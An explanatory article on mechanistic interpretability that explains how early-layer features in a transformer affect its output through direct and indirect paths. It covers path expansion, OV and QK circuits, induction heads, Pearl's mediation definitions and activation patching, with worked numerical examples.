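# Direct and indirect effects of early-layer features on a transformer's output

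## How a feature reaches the output, and what direct and indirect effects are

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks compute their outputs, try to trace a prediction back to quantities inside the network. One such quantity is a feature, a direction in the network's internal vector space that tends to correspond to a recognisable property of the text, such as the current word being a first name. A feature in an early layer can influence the prediction along many routes. Its influence along routes that lead straight to the output is called its direct effect, and its influence through later parts of the network is called its indirect effect. Researchers borrowed both terms from the statistical study of causes.

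### One token's way through a transformer

Most work on this subject concerns decoder-only transformers, such as the GPT models. These models split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and look up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). That paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the description of the architecture that much of the field now uses.

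The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each block adds its output to the stream instead of replacing what was there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer in two steps, with h for the stream as it enters:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each block adds its output to the stream, so the final stream at a position is the sum of the token's embedding and every block's output at that position.

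An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. At each position a head computes a weight for that position and for every earlier one. The weights sum to one and make up the attention pattern. The head then puts the stream vector from each of those positions through a fixed linear map and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the head's output at position i is

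Σ a(i, j) · x(j) · W_OV, summed over all positions j ≤ i,

where x(j) is the stream at position j, a(i, j) is the attention weight, and W_OV is the matrix of the OV circuit, which sets what the head writes. Another matrix, that of the QK circuit, sets the weights. The MLP has no such view of other positions. It maps the stream at one position into a hidden layer, typically four times as wide, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), and maps the result back.

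A normalisation step rescales the vector before each block uses it, and again after the last block. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The unembedding matrix then turns the rescaled vector into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

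Because the unembedding is linear, each logit is a sum of contributions from the separate components if the normalisation factor is treated as a constant. In fact, the factor changes with the stream. For example, if the stream has two entries, (1, 1), and a logit equals the first entry after normalisation, the root mean square is 1 and the logit is 1. If a feature then adds 6 to the second entry, the stream becomes (1, 7), the root mean square rises to 5, and the logit falls to 0.2, although the feature added nothing to the first entry. In a stream with thousands of entries, a single write normally changes the factor far less, and analysts tend to hold it fixed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), for instance, uses the factor's value from the unaltered run, which makes the read-out linear.

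### What a feature is

In the narrow and most common sense, a feature is a direction v in activation space, with an activation a that gives its strength on a particular token. The residual stream at a position is roughly a sum of terms a·v, one for each active feature. To find these directions, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature, and its coefficient is the feature's activation.

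Researchers have not settled whether models store everything this way. Barez and colleagues count successful steering along single directions as evidence for this view, but also list counterexamples in which a representation spreads over several interacting subspaces or depends on nonlinear transformations. They treat linear representation as an approximation that holds in some settings. Models may also encode more features than the stream has dimensions, a hypothesis called superposition. If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of others.

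### The routes open to an early feature

When an early layer writes a·v into the residual stream at some position, that term stays in the sum, and every later component at that position receives it unless a later write cancels it.

The unembedding can read the feature directly from the residual stream. Through this direct path, the feature adds a·(v·u)/σ to a token's logit, where u is that token's unembedding vector (with the learned factors folded in) and σ is the normalisation factor. With a = 4, v·u = 0.5 and σ = 2, the logit rises by 1, which multiplies the token's odds by about 2.7. Elhage and colleagues discuss this path for token embeddings, where it seems to help with common word pairs, such as by making "Obama" more likely after "Barack" without any attention or MLP involved.

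Attention heads can also copy the feature to another position, often changing it on the way. Ignoring normalisation, a head that gives the feature's position an attention weight of 0.3 writes 0.3 · a · (v W_OV) at that other position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and features for "Sally" on the earlier token contribute strongly to the "Sally" logit at the end of the prompt.

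A feature can change where a head attends, even if the head doesn't move the feature's own direction to another position. A head scores each pair of positions by combining a query from the position that receives information with a key from the position that may supply it, and the feature can change either one. The softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, so raising one weight lowers the others. If there are two positions with equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.5. If a feature adds 1.1 to one of the scores, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. This halves the other position's contribution to the head's output, even if the feature was never active there.

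Finally, MLPs can process the feature, and the result depends on what else is in the stream. For example, if the rest of the stream brings a ReLU neuron's input to −1 and the feature adds 0.8, the input is −0.2 and the neuron outputs 0. On a prompt where the rest of the stream brings the input to 0, the same feature activation makes the neuron output 0.8.

A feature can take several of these routes in sequence. For example, a head can copy the feature, an MLP can transform the copy, and the result can change where a later head attends. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) shows that a residual network of two blocks has four paths. Each path can go through a block or around it, so the number of paths doubles with each block. A feature written at the end of the first layer of a 12-layer transformer has 22 blocks ahead of it, two in each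 remaining layer, and therefore 2²², or about 4.2 million, paths to the output. Counting the heads within a block or the positions in the text separately gives even more.

### The feature's own position and later ones

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the residual stream and attention as two kinds of highway in a transformer. The residual stream carries information through the layers at one token, and attention carries it across tokens. Only attention moves information between positions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives a formal account of the architecture in which the MLP processes each position independently and attention heads read the current position and those before it.

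A feature therefore cannot affect predictions at earlier positions. It can affect the prediction at its own position by every route, including the direct path and attention heads, since a head can attend to the position it writes to. Its effect on a prediction at a later position must pass through attention at least once, either because a head carries information across or because the feature, acting as a key, changes how much a head carries. Kamath and colleagues make the same distinction for one feature's influence on another, which goes entirely through attention between positions but is partly direct within a single position.

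The "Sally" features are on an early token, but the unembedding that produces the answer uses only the residual stream at the last token. Measuring only the direct path would therefore give these features a contribution of exactly zero, however much the answer depends on them.

### Total, direct and indirect effect

The standard definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first appeared in 2001). In one of its examples, a drug gives some patients a headache, and they take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. The aspirin is a mediator, an intermediate cause that carries part of the drug's effect.

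Let x₀ stand for no drug and x₁ for the drug. Y is the patient's health, and Z(x) is the amount of aspirin the patient would take under condition x. For a single patient, Pearl's definitions are:

Total effect = Y(x₁) − Y(x₀)

Natural direct effect = Y(x₁, Z(x₀)) − Y(x₀)

Natural indirect effect = Y(x₀, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₀)

All three effects are changes in health compared with not taking the drug. For the total effect, the patient takes the drug and as much aspirin as it leads him to take. For the direct effect, he takes the drug but only as much aspirin as he would have taken without it. For the indirect effect, he goes without the drug but takes the aspirin that the drug would have led him to take. Suppose the drug by itself adds 5 points on some health scale and the extra aspirin subtracts 2. Then the direct effect is 5, the indirect effect is −2 and the total effect is 3.

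The direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect here because the two influences add. Pearl shows that this always holds in linear models, and describes a patient for whom it fails. The patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. If aspirin is held at its untreated level of none, the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone doesn't help either, the natural indirect effect is also zero. Yet the patient recovers when taking the drug. The whole benefit comes from an interaction between the drug and the aspirin, which neither effect includes.

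The same patient example shows how the natural direct effect differs from what Pearl calls the controlled direct effect, for which the experimenter chooses the mediator's level. If the experimenter fixes the aspirin at a suitable dose in both conditions, the drug's benefit appears. A direct effect can therefore be zero or large depending on the level at which the mediators are held, and an analyst faces the same choice whenever they freeze part of a network.

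For a feature in a transformer, x₁ is its activation on the current prompt and x₀ is a reference value, such as zero or its activation on another prompt. Y is usually a logit or the difference between two logits, and Z is the set of later components the analyst has chosen. Natural effects are easier to measure in networks than in patients, because measuring them requires observing the same individual both with and without the treatment. This is rarely possible in medicine, but Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that one can run a model on the same text under any intervention and compare the outputs.

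Transformers are harder to analyse in another way, because softmax, normalisation and MLPs are all nonlinear. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the residual stream also provides a way around every mediator. The part of a feature's influence that goes through a head and the part that goes around it can meet again in a later nonlinear step, so there is no general reason to expect the two to sum to the total effect.

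Pearl also extends the definitions from variables to paths. A path-specific effect is the effect of a change along chosen paths while the inputs to all other paths keep their reference values. This is useful for transformers because one head can receive the same feature both in its keys and in the values it copies. Replacing the head's whole output mixes these two influences, while intervening on paths can separate them.

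### Direct with respect to what

The drug's "direct" effect passes through the stomach, the bloodstream and a series of chemical reactions. It counts as direct only because aspirin is the one named mediator. Inside a network, whether an effect counts as direct also depends on which mediators are named, and there are many to choose from. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys studies that use full layers, MLP outputs, attention heads, single neurons or directions in activation space. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that one can also draw the same computation as a coarse graph or a fine one, so a single step in one graph may be several in another.

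Three influential papers use "direct" in different senses. For McGrath and colleagues, a direct effect passes through no other component, which leaves only the straight path to the unembedding. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how the model GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence. It excludes only other attention heads, so its direct paths may run through MLPs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) excludes other features. It replaces the MLPs with sparse features and holds the attention patterns fixed, so a direct effect between two features includes everything that heads carry from one to the other without passing through a third feature. The three usages classify the routes from an early feature to a logit as follows.

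| Route from the feature to the logit | McGrath and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Ameisen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight down the residual stream | direct | direct | direct |
| Through a later MLP | indirect | direct | indirect |
| Copied by a later head | indirect | indirect | direct |
| Through a change in where a head attends | indirect | indirect | left out |

The "Sally" features therefore have no direct effect on the final logit by McGrath's definition but a strong one by Ameisen's.

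Whether an effect is direct, meaning that it passes through no other feature, depends on where in the network the features are. The features of Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs, so an effect can travel along the residual stream past many layers and still be direct. Kamath and colleagues instead train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. Their direct effects connect only neighbouring layers, and each is the sum of an attention part, an MLP part and a part that the stream carries unchanged. In such a graph, a feature that merely persists from an early layer to the last one reaches the output indirectly, through a feature in every layer between.

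## Path expansion in 2021 and the split into OV and QK circuits

A single path has a definite contribution only if the output is a sum over paths. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues showed that the output of a simplified transformer is exactly such a sum once its attention patterns are known, and they called their method path expansion. It gives one matrix for the direct path and another for the copying route, both of which can be computed from the model's weights. A separate calculation with a different matrix determines where the heads attend.

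The analysis uses considerably simplified models, which have no MLPs and at most two layers, typically with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each. The derivation also ignores biases and normalisation, which Elhage and colleagues regard as a superficial change. Position signals enter only where the heads compute queries and keys, so the residual stream at each position starts as only the token's embedding.

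### A head as two matrices

Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, so a matrix stands to the left of the vector it acts on and a product of matrices reads from right to left. In this notation, a head computes its output at position i in three steps:

v(j) = W_V x(j), for every position j ≤ i

r(i) = Σ a(i, j) · v(j), summed over j

h(i) = W_O r(i)

The value matrix W_V shrinks each stream vector to the head's own 64 dimensions. The attention weights a(i, j) mix the results, and the output matrix W_O expands the mixture back to the width of the stream. Because W_O is the same for all positions, one can move it inside the sum:

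h(i) = Σ a(i, j) · W_O W_V x(j)

The value and output matrices therefore always act as a pair, with the product W_OV = W_O W_V. The query and key matrices form a similar pair. The query is W_Q x(i), the key is W_K x(j), and the attention score is their dot product:

s(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x(j) = x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j)

Before the softmax, the model usually divides the scores by the square root of the head's dimension.

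Elhage and colleagues summarise the head as A ⊗ W_OV, where A is the table of attention weights. A mixes information across positions, and W_OV transforms the content of each vector. A feature with direction f and activation 2 at position j adds 2 · a(i, j) · W_OV f to the head's output at position i and 2 · x(i)ᵀ W_QK f to the score. These amounts depend on different matrices, so a feature can strongly affect one and barely affect the other.

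### One layer, multiplied out

A model with no layers embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Its logits are W_U W_E t(i), where W_E is the embedding matrix, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and t(i) is a vector with a 1 in the entry for the token at position i and 0 everywhere else. These logits depend only on the current token, so the best the model can learn is how often each token follows any given token.

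With one attention layer, W_U acts on the embedding and on each head's output separately:

logits(i) = W_U W_E t(i) + Σ aʰ(i, j) · W_U W_OVʰ W_E t(j), summed over heads h and positions j

The same result in the notation of Elhage and colleagues is

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ Aʰ ⊗ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E), summed over heads h,

where Id is the identity and indicates that nothing moves between positions. A model with 12 heads has 13 terms, each of which is a complete path from token to logit. The term W_U W_E is the direct path. In a model with heads, it no longer matches the token-pair statistics exactly, because other terms predict part of them and the direct path fills in what they leave out.

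Each head's matrix W_U W_OVʰ W_E has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the change in one token's logit when the head attends fully to another. With about 50,000 tokens, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, but its rank is at most 64. The corresponding matrix for attention scores, W_Eᵀ W_QKʰ W_E, shows which tokens attend to which.

Elhage and colleagues searched both tables for large entries and found three-token patterns they call skip-trigrams, such as "keep … in" followed by "mind". Most heads copy, meaning that they raise the logit of whichever token they attend to. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads by a summary measure based on eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues note that this measure is imperfect, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some of the tokens it is supposed to copy.

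The tables also show a limitation of a single head. Its effect on a logit is an attention weight times an OV entry, and the OV entry depends only on the source token and the predicted token. If a head uses "keep" to make "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models' heads.

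### Frozen attention

The expanded sum is not linear in the tokens, because the attention weights inside it also depend on them. Elhage and colleagues address this with a thought experiment in which they run the model twice. They record every head's attention pattern on the first run and force the heads to use those patterns on the second. The logits in the second run are then a linear function of the tokens, and the contributions of tokens, heads and features add up exactly.

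This frozen model gives the same output as the original on the recorded prompt. Changing a token or removing a feature can make their outputs differ, because the original recomputes its attention and the frozen model does not. Freezing attention therefore shows what a feature contributed given where the heads attended, but leaves out any effect the feature had on where they attended.

### Virtual weights

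Path expansion also applies to parts of a path that begin and end inside the network. If an early component writes to the residual stream with output matrix W_O and a later one reads from it with input matrix W_I, the product W_I W_O gives the connection between them, however many layers separate them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. The virtual weight between a feature with direction f and a neuron with input weights w is the number w·f. If it is 0.3 and the feature's activation is 2, the feature adds 0.6 to the neuron's input through the residual stream alone.

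An attention head has three input matrices, for queries, keys and values, so an earlier component connects to it through three sets of virtual weights. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) distinguishes these from the head's own QK and OV matrices, which describe what happens inside the head. The paper also notes that in transformers with normalisation, virtual weights describe a connection only up to a rescaling that changes with the input.

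A large virtual weight is not necessarily useful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested this on a one-layer transformer with an MLP but no normalisation, so that the matrix products were exact. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict the MLP's output from its input through features. They then multiplied out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

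On the direct path, the largest weight from the token "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight could only make predictions worse. Turner, Wu and Batson attribute it to superposition, since the model has to fit 4,096 tokens and 4,096 features into a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The weight did little harm because the other paths lowered the logit of "utions" enough to keep its probability low.

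They also ranked all the virtual weights by how much each one shifts the output probabilities on real text. Removing the 70% with the smallest effect raised the loss, which measures the model's prediction error, by only about 0.01 nats from 3.38. Choosing which weights to remove by size alone raised the loss far more. So a large dot product between an early feature and a token's unembedding shows that a direct connection exists, but it takes data from real text to tell whether that connection matters.

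### Two layers and three kinds of composition

With a second attention layer, the product has another factor, and multiplying it out gives a new kind of term. For heads g in the first layer and h in the second, Elhage and colleagues obtain:

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E
 + Σ Aᵏ ⊗ (W_U W_OVᵏ W_E), summed over all heads k in both layers
 + Σ (Aʰ Aᵍ) ⊗ (W_U W_OVʰ W_OVᵍ W_E), summed over all pairs g, h

A two-layer attention-only model with 12 heads in each layer has one direct path, 24 single-head terms and 144 terms for pairs of heads, or 169 in all. Each further layer multiplies the number of terms by 13, so a model with 12 such layers would have about 23 trillion.

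The terms for pairs come from V-composition, in which the second head's value matrix reads what the first head wrote. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it behaves like a single head, with attention pattern Aʰ Aᵍ and OV matrix W_OVʰ W_OVᵍ. If head g at position 3 attends to position 1 with weight 0.4, and head h at position 5 attends to position 3 with weight 0.5, the virtual head moves information from position 1 to position 5 through position 3 with weight 0.2. When both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this may be why they often saw heads that attend to the previous token but never a single head that attends two tokens back.

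The first layer can also change where the second layer attends. To see how, write the stream after the first layer as x(i) = e(i) + c(i), the embedding plus everything that first-layer heads wrote. The score of a second-layer head then has four parts:

s(i, j) = e(i)ᵀ W_QK e(j) + c(i)ᵀ W_QK e(j) + e(i)ᵀ W_QK c(j) + c(i)ᵀ W_QK c(j)

The part with c(i) and e(j) is Q-composition, because the earlier heads' output enters through the query. The part with e(i) and c(j) is K-composition, where that output enters through the key, and in the last part it enters through both. The score splits in the same way for a feature in the residual stream, whether a head, an MLP or the embedding wrote it.

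These parts sum exactly to the attention score, but not to the attention weight, because the softmax comes afterwards. V-composition of two heads produces something that still works like a head. Q- and K-composition do not reduce to anything so simple, and they allow attention patterns that no one-layer model can produce.

To see which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues compared the sizes of matrix products. For K-composition, the score is

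‖W_QKʰ W_OVᵍ‖ / (‖W_QKʰ‖ · ‖W_OVᵍ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. They used W_QKʰ transposed for Q-composition and W_OVʰ for V-composition, and subtracted the score that random matrices of the same shapes would get. In the two-layer model they studied, the only notable result was K-composition between several second-layer heads and a single head in the first layer, which mostly attends to the previous token.

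The figure showing this contained an error, which Elhage and colleagues later corrected. Their software had sped up the calculation by reordering the matrices in the product, which is valid for traces and eigenvalues but changes the Frobenius norm. The original figure showed a single first-layer head, the previous-token head, doing all the composing. The corrected figure still shows K-composition with that head, but it also shows more composition elsewhere. In particular, two second-layer heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

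### Induction heads

These second-layer heads are induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Potters" into "Pot" and "ters". If the text contains "Potters" once and then "Pot" again, the model should predict "ters" next, and it uses both layers to do this.

At the first "ters", the previous-token head attends one position back and writes information about "Pot" into the residual stream. At the second "Pot", the induction head forms its query from the current token. Its QK matrix gives a high score where the query matches the key, and the key at "ters" now contains the information about "Pot". The head therefore attends to "ters", and its OV matrix copies that token and raises its logit. If there is no earlier match, the head attends to the first token of the text, where its value vector is small, and adds almost nothing.

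Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about which word follows which are useless. The induction heads still attended to the right places. The researchers also checked the eigenvalues of the heads' matrices, which should be positive if the OV matrix copies tokens and the K-composition part of the score matches identical ones, as the account requires. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both measures. The researchers had picked out these heads for their large K-composition, but a large product of matrices need not have positive eigenvalues, so the check was not circular.

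The matching term is still only one of many in the attention score. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) notes this and adds that one has to confirm that the matching term outweighs the others, which the matrices can suppress. The behaviour of these heads on random sequences is good evidence that it does, since a match with an earlier token is the only thing in those sequences that could guide their attention.

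The information about "Pot" at the position of "ters" is a clear example of an early write that matters only through attention. It makes the induction head attend to "ters", but it need not contribute to what the head copies. With attention frozen, deleting it from the keys would not change the logit of "ters". Gradients can miss it as well, as Elhage and colleagues remark. When a position has attention weight w, the weight changes with the position's score at a rate of w(1 − w). This rate is 0.25 at w = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at w = 0.99, so the key seems unimportant when the head relies on it most.

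### Measuring the terms by their order

Small composition scores suggested that virtual attention heads did little in the two-layer model, but 144 small terms could still add up. Elhage and colleagues therefore measured their joint effect by running the model several times and reusing what they had saved:

1. They ran the model normally and saved all attention patterns.
2. They ran it again with the saved patterns. Each head computed an output, which they saved, but they added zeros to the stream in its place. Only the direct path reached the logits.
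3. They ran it once more with the saved patterns, computed and saved new head outputs, and added the outputs from step 2 to the stream. Those outputs depended on the embedding alone, so the logits now contained the direct path and all single-head terms.
4. They repeated this with the outputs saved in step 3, which include the effect of one head on another. In a two-layer model, this restores the complete output.

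A numerical example shows why this works. Suppose the embedding is 1 and the model has two layers with one head each. The first head multiplies its input by 0.5, and the second multiplies its input by 0.2. Step 2 gives 1, and step 3 gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. In step 3 the second head's input was 1.5 and its output was 0.3, so step 4 gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8, the same as the full model. The 0.1 difference between steps 3 and 4 is the virtual head's contribution, 0.5 × 0.2.

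The change in loss at each step measures how much that order of terms adds to the lower orders already included. The virtual heads had a fairly small effect. Most of the model's performance came from the direct path and the single-head terms, and the second layer was the one to focus on among the single-head terms. Elhage and colleagues expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models, which have far more of them, because the number of possible pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers and the number of triples with the cube.

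The experiment doesn't test Q- and K-composition. The saved attention patterns come from the intact model, so they already include the first layer's effect on where the second layer attends. In step 3, an induction head therefore attends to the right token even though its value matrix reads only the embedding. The resulting improvement in loss is attributed to the second-layer head, not to the previous-token head that made it possible. Elhage and colleagues say that the result shows only that V-composition is unimportant, and that a variant of the algorithm could isolate Q- and K-composition. An early feature that works mainly by directing later attention would also look unimportant by this measure.

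Later work on an even smaller model also suggests that earlier layers affect later ones mainly through attention patterns. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained models on sequences in which one name appears twice and another appears once, with the name that appears once as the correct answer. The models had no MLPs or normalisation, so the path expansion holds exactly. In a model with two layers of one head each, the second layer used the first layer's output mainly through its queries and keys.

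However, the task does not require composition, since Adhikari found that a single layer with two heads solves it perfectly. One head raises the logits of both names, while the other raises the correct name's logit and lowers the wrong one's. Their outputs roughly cancel for the wrong name and add up for the correct one. The same behaviour can therefore come from two separate single-head terms in one model and from composition between layers in another, so the behaviour alone is not enough to determine which routes a feature takes.

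### MLPs and normalisation

Path expansion can go as far as the input of an MLP. Like the logits, the inputs to the neurons in a one-layer model are a sum of a direct term (W_I W_E) and one term per head (W_I W_OVʰ W_E). The map from the last MLP's output to the logits is also linear, but the nonlinear function inside the MLP prevents the same expansion through it. For example, if a ReLU neuron with a threshold of 1 receives 0.6 from each of two paths, it outputs 0.2, though either path alone would leave it at 0. Dividing that 0.2 between the two paths requires a further rule.

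Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, extended the expansion to networks with nonlinear blocks. They approximate each nonlinear block with polynomials, similar to a Taylor series, around the separate contributions that enter it. The output becomes a sum of path terms plus a remainder. In a linear network the remainder is zero, and the result is the original expansion. In general the remainder is not zero, even with higher-degree polynomials, although in their experiments the expanded logits could come close to the real model's.

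Normalisation interferes less with path expansion, because its only nonlinear step rescales the whole vector by one number. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat it as a reweighting of all the paths that go through that step. The scaling factor differs between tokens and between layers, which makes the sizes of the paths' contributions hard to compare.

Omitting the MLPs leaves a much larger gap, since they hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many heads also use MLP outputs, so attention-only analysis can explain less than the remaining third of the model. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless found many induction heads in large models, again built on K-composition with a previous-token head.

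### One feature through one head

Even without MLPs or normalisation, the division into an OV part and a QK part is not unique. For example, a feature could have activation 2 at an early position and a direction whose dot product with a target token's unembedding vector is 0.4. The direct path would then add 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the target's logit at that position and nothing at later positions.

A head at the later position can attend to the feature's position or to one other. The value at the other position is worth 0 logits, meaning that the head would not change the target's logit if it attended only there. Without the feature, both positions have a score of 0, and the value at the feature's position is worth 1 logit. The feature raises that position's score to ln 4 (about 1.39) and its value to 3 logits. The attention weight on the position is then 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, compared with 0.5 without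 the feature. The head's contribution to the target's logit is the weight times the value:

| Attention weight | Value without the feature (1) | Value with the feature (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the feature (0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| With the feature (0.8) | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The feature's total effect is 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9. The other two cells combine the weight from one run with the value from the other, which happens only if someone intervenes on the model.

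With attention frozen at 0.8, the feature's effect through the value (the OV part) is 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6, and the remaining 0.3 is the QK part. With attention frozen at 0.5, the OV part is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 and the QK part is 0.9. Both splits add up to 1.9, but they differ by 0.6, which is the change in weight (0.3) times the change in value (2). The arithmetic does not determine whether this amount belongs to the OV part or the QK part.

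Both choices follow standard methods. Frozen attention, as Elhage and colleagues describe it, uses the attention patterns from the actual run, with the feature present, and gives 1.6. Pearl's natural direct effect, with the attention pattern as the mediator, uses the pattern from the run without the feature and gives 1.0. An analyst who reports an OV effect therefore has to say which run the attention patterns came from.

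Turner, Wu and Batson derive a formula for the QK part that shows what it depends on. When one removes an amount s from the score of a position with weight w, the head's contribution to a logit changes by

((r − 1) / r) · (v − m), with r = 1 − w(1 − e^(−s)),

where v is what the value at that position is worth and m is the head's contribution before the change, an average of all the values weighted by attention. In the example w = 0.8 and s = ln 4, so r = 0.4 and the first factor is −1.5. With the feature in the value, v = 3 and m = 2.4, and removing the feature from the score lowers the logit by 0.9. Without it, v = 1 and m = 0.8, and the logit falls by 0.3. These are the two QK parts found above.

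The QK part also depends on positions where the feature is not active, because the formula contains the difference between v and m. Suppose the value at the other position were worth 3 logits instead of 0. The OV part would still be 1.6 or 1.0, depending on where one freezes attention. If the value at the feature's position included the feature, both positions would be worth 3 logits, so moving attention between them would have no effect and the QK part would be 0. If that value excluded the feature, attention would move from a position worth 3 logits to one worth 1, and the QK part would be −0.6.

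## Measuring direct and indirect effects by intervention, 2020 to 2023

Path expansion gives exact contributions only in models without MLPs. For a full transformer, researchers usually change a component's activation during a run and measure how the output changes. Vig and colleagues brought this approach to language models in 2020 as causal mediation analysis. They used Pearl's definitions of direct and indirect effects, with attention heads and neurons as the mediators.

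### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues studied gender stereotypes in GPT-2 models with between 82 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Some of their prompts combined 17 templates with 169 professions, as in "The nurse said that". In their worked example, the model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" as the next word and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined an effect as the relative change in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

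They used these prompts to study neurons. To study attention heads, they used prompts in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer. The intervention changed "she" to "he". To measure a head's indirect effect, they kept "she" in the prompt but gave the head the attention weights it had with "he". To measure the direct effect, they changed the prompt to "he" but held the head's weights at their values for "she".

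The mediator in this experiment is a head's attention weights, not its output, so if a head copies different content with the same weights, that change counts toward the direct effect. The indirect effect therefore corresponds to the QK route, and the direct effect to everything that remains when attention is frozen. When Vig and colleagues intervened on all heads at once, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every GPT-2 model except the smallest, so in those models the pronoun influenced the continuation mostly by changing where heads attended. The prompts favour this result, since the continuation depends on which earlier noun the pronoun refers to.

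In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. Across the GPT-2 models, the sum of the heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3%.

The neurons' separate effects summed to only 4.0 in GPT-2 small, against 112.3 for all neurons together. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify each other's effects. However, they measured effects as changes in a ratio, which can produce such a gap even if the neurons' effects on the logits add. If 1,000 neurons each raised the logit difference between "he" and "she" by 0.005, each neuron alone would raise the ratio by about 0.5%, and the separate effects would sum to about 5. Together the neurons would raise the logit difference by 5, which would multiply the ratio by 148, for an effect of 147.

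Vig and colleagues also found that the total effect was approximately the sum of the direct and indirect effects, although transformers are far from linear. In the notation used earlier for Pearl's definitions, this requires

Y(x₁) − Y(x₁, Z(x₀)) = Y(x₀, Z(x₁)) − Y(x₀).

Additivity requires that changing the mediator have the same effect whichever prompt the rest of the model processes. Vig and colleagues compared the two sides of this equality for every head and example. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and passed through zero, but individual cases varied considerably (R² = 0.78). *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* attributes the approximate match to the small difference between the prompts. Changing one pronoun moves the activations only a little, which limits how strongly a head and the rest of the model can interact. There is less reason to expect additivity when the prompts differ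 more.

### Activation patching

Researchers now call inserting an activation from one prompt into a run on another "activation patching". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes three runs. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris". The corrupted run uses a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted run with a chosen activation from the clean run, and any shift back towards "Paris" measures that activation's importance. The paper recommends measuring the shift as a logit difference, partly because this also reveals components that work against the right answer.

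Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted prompt into the clean run. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call this noising, and the version that restores the clean answer denoising. If x₁ is the clean prompt, noising measures the left side of the equation above and denoising measures the right side. The two can disagree completely. If an output needs both of two components, corrupting either one breaks the output, but restoring only one does nothing. The reverse happens when either component is enough, because restoring one repairs the output and corrupting only one does nothing.

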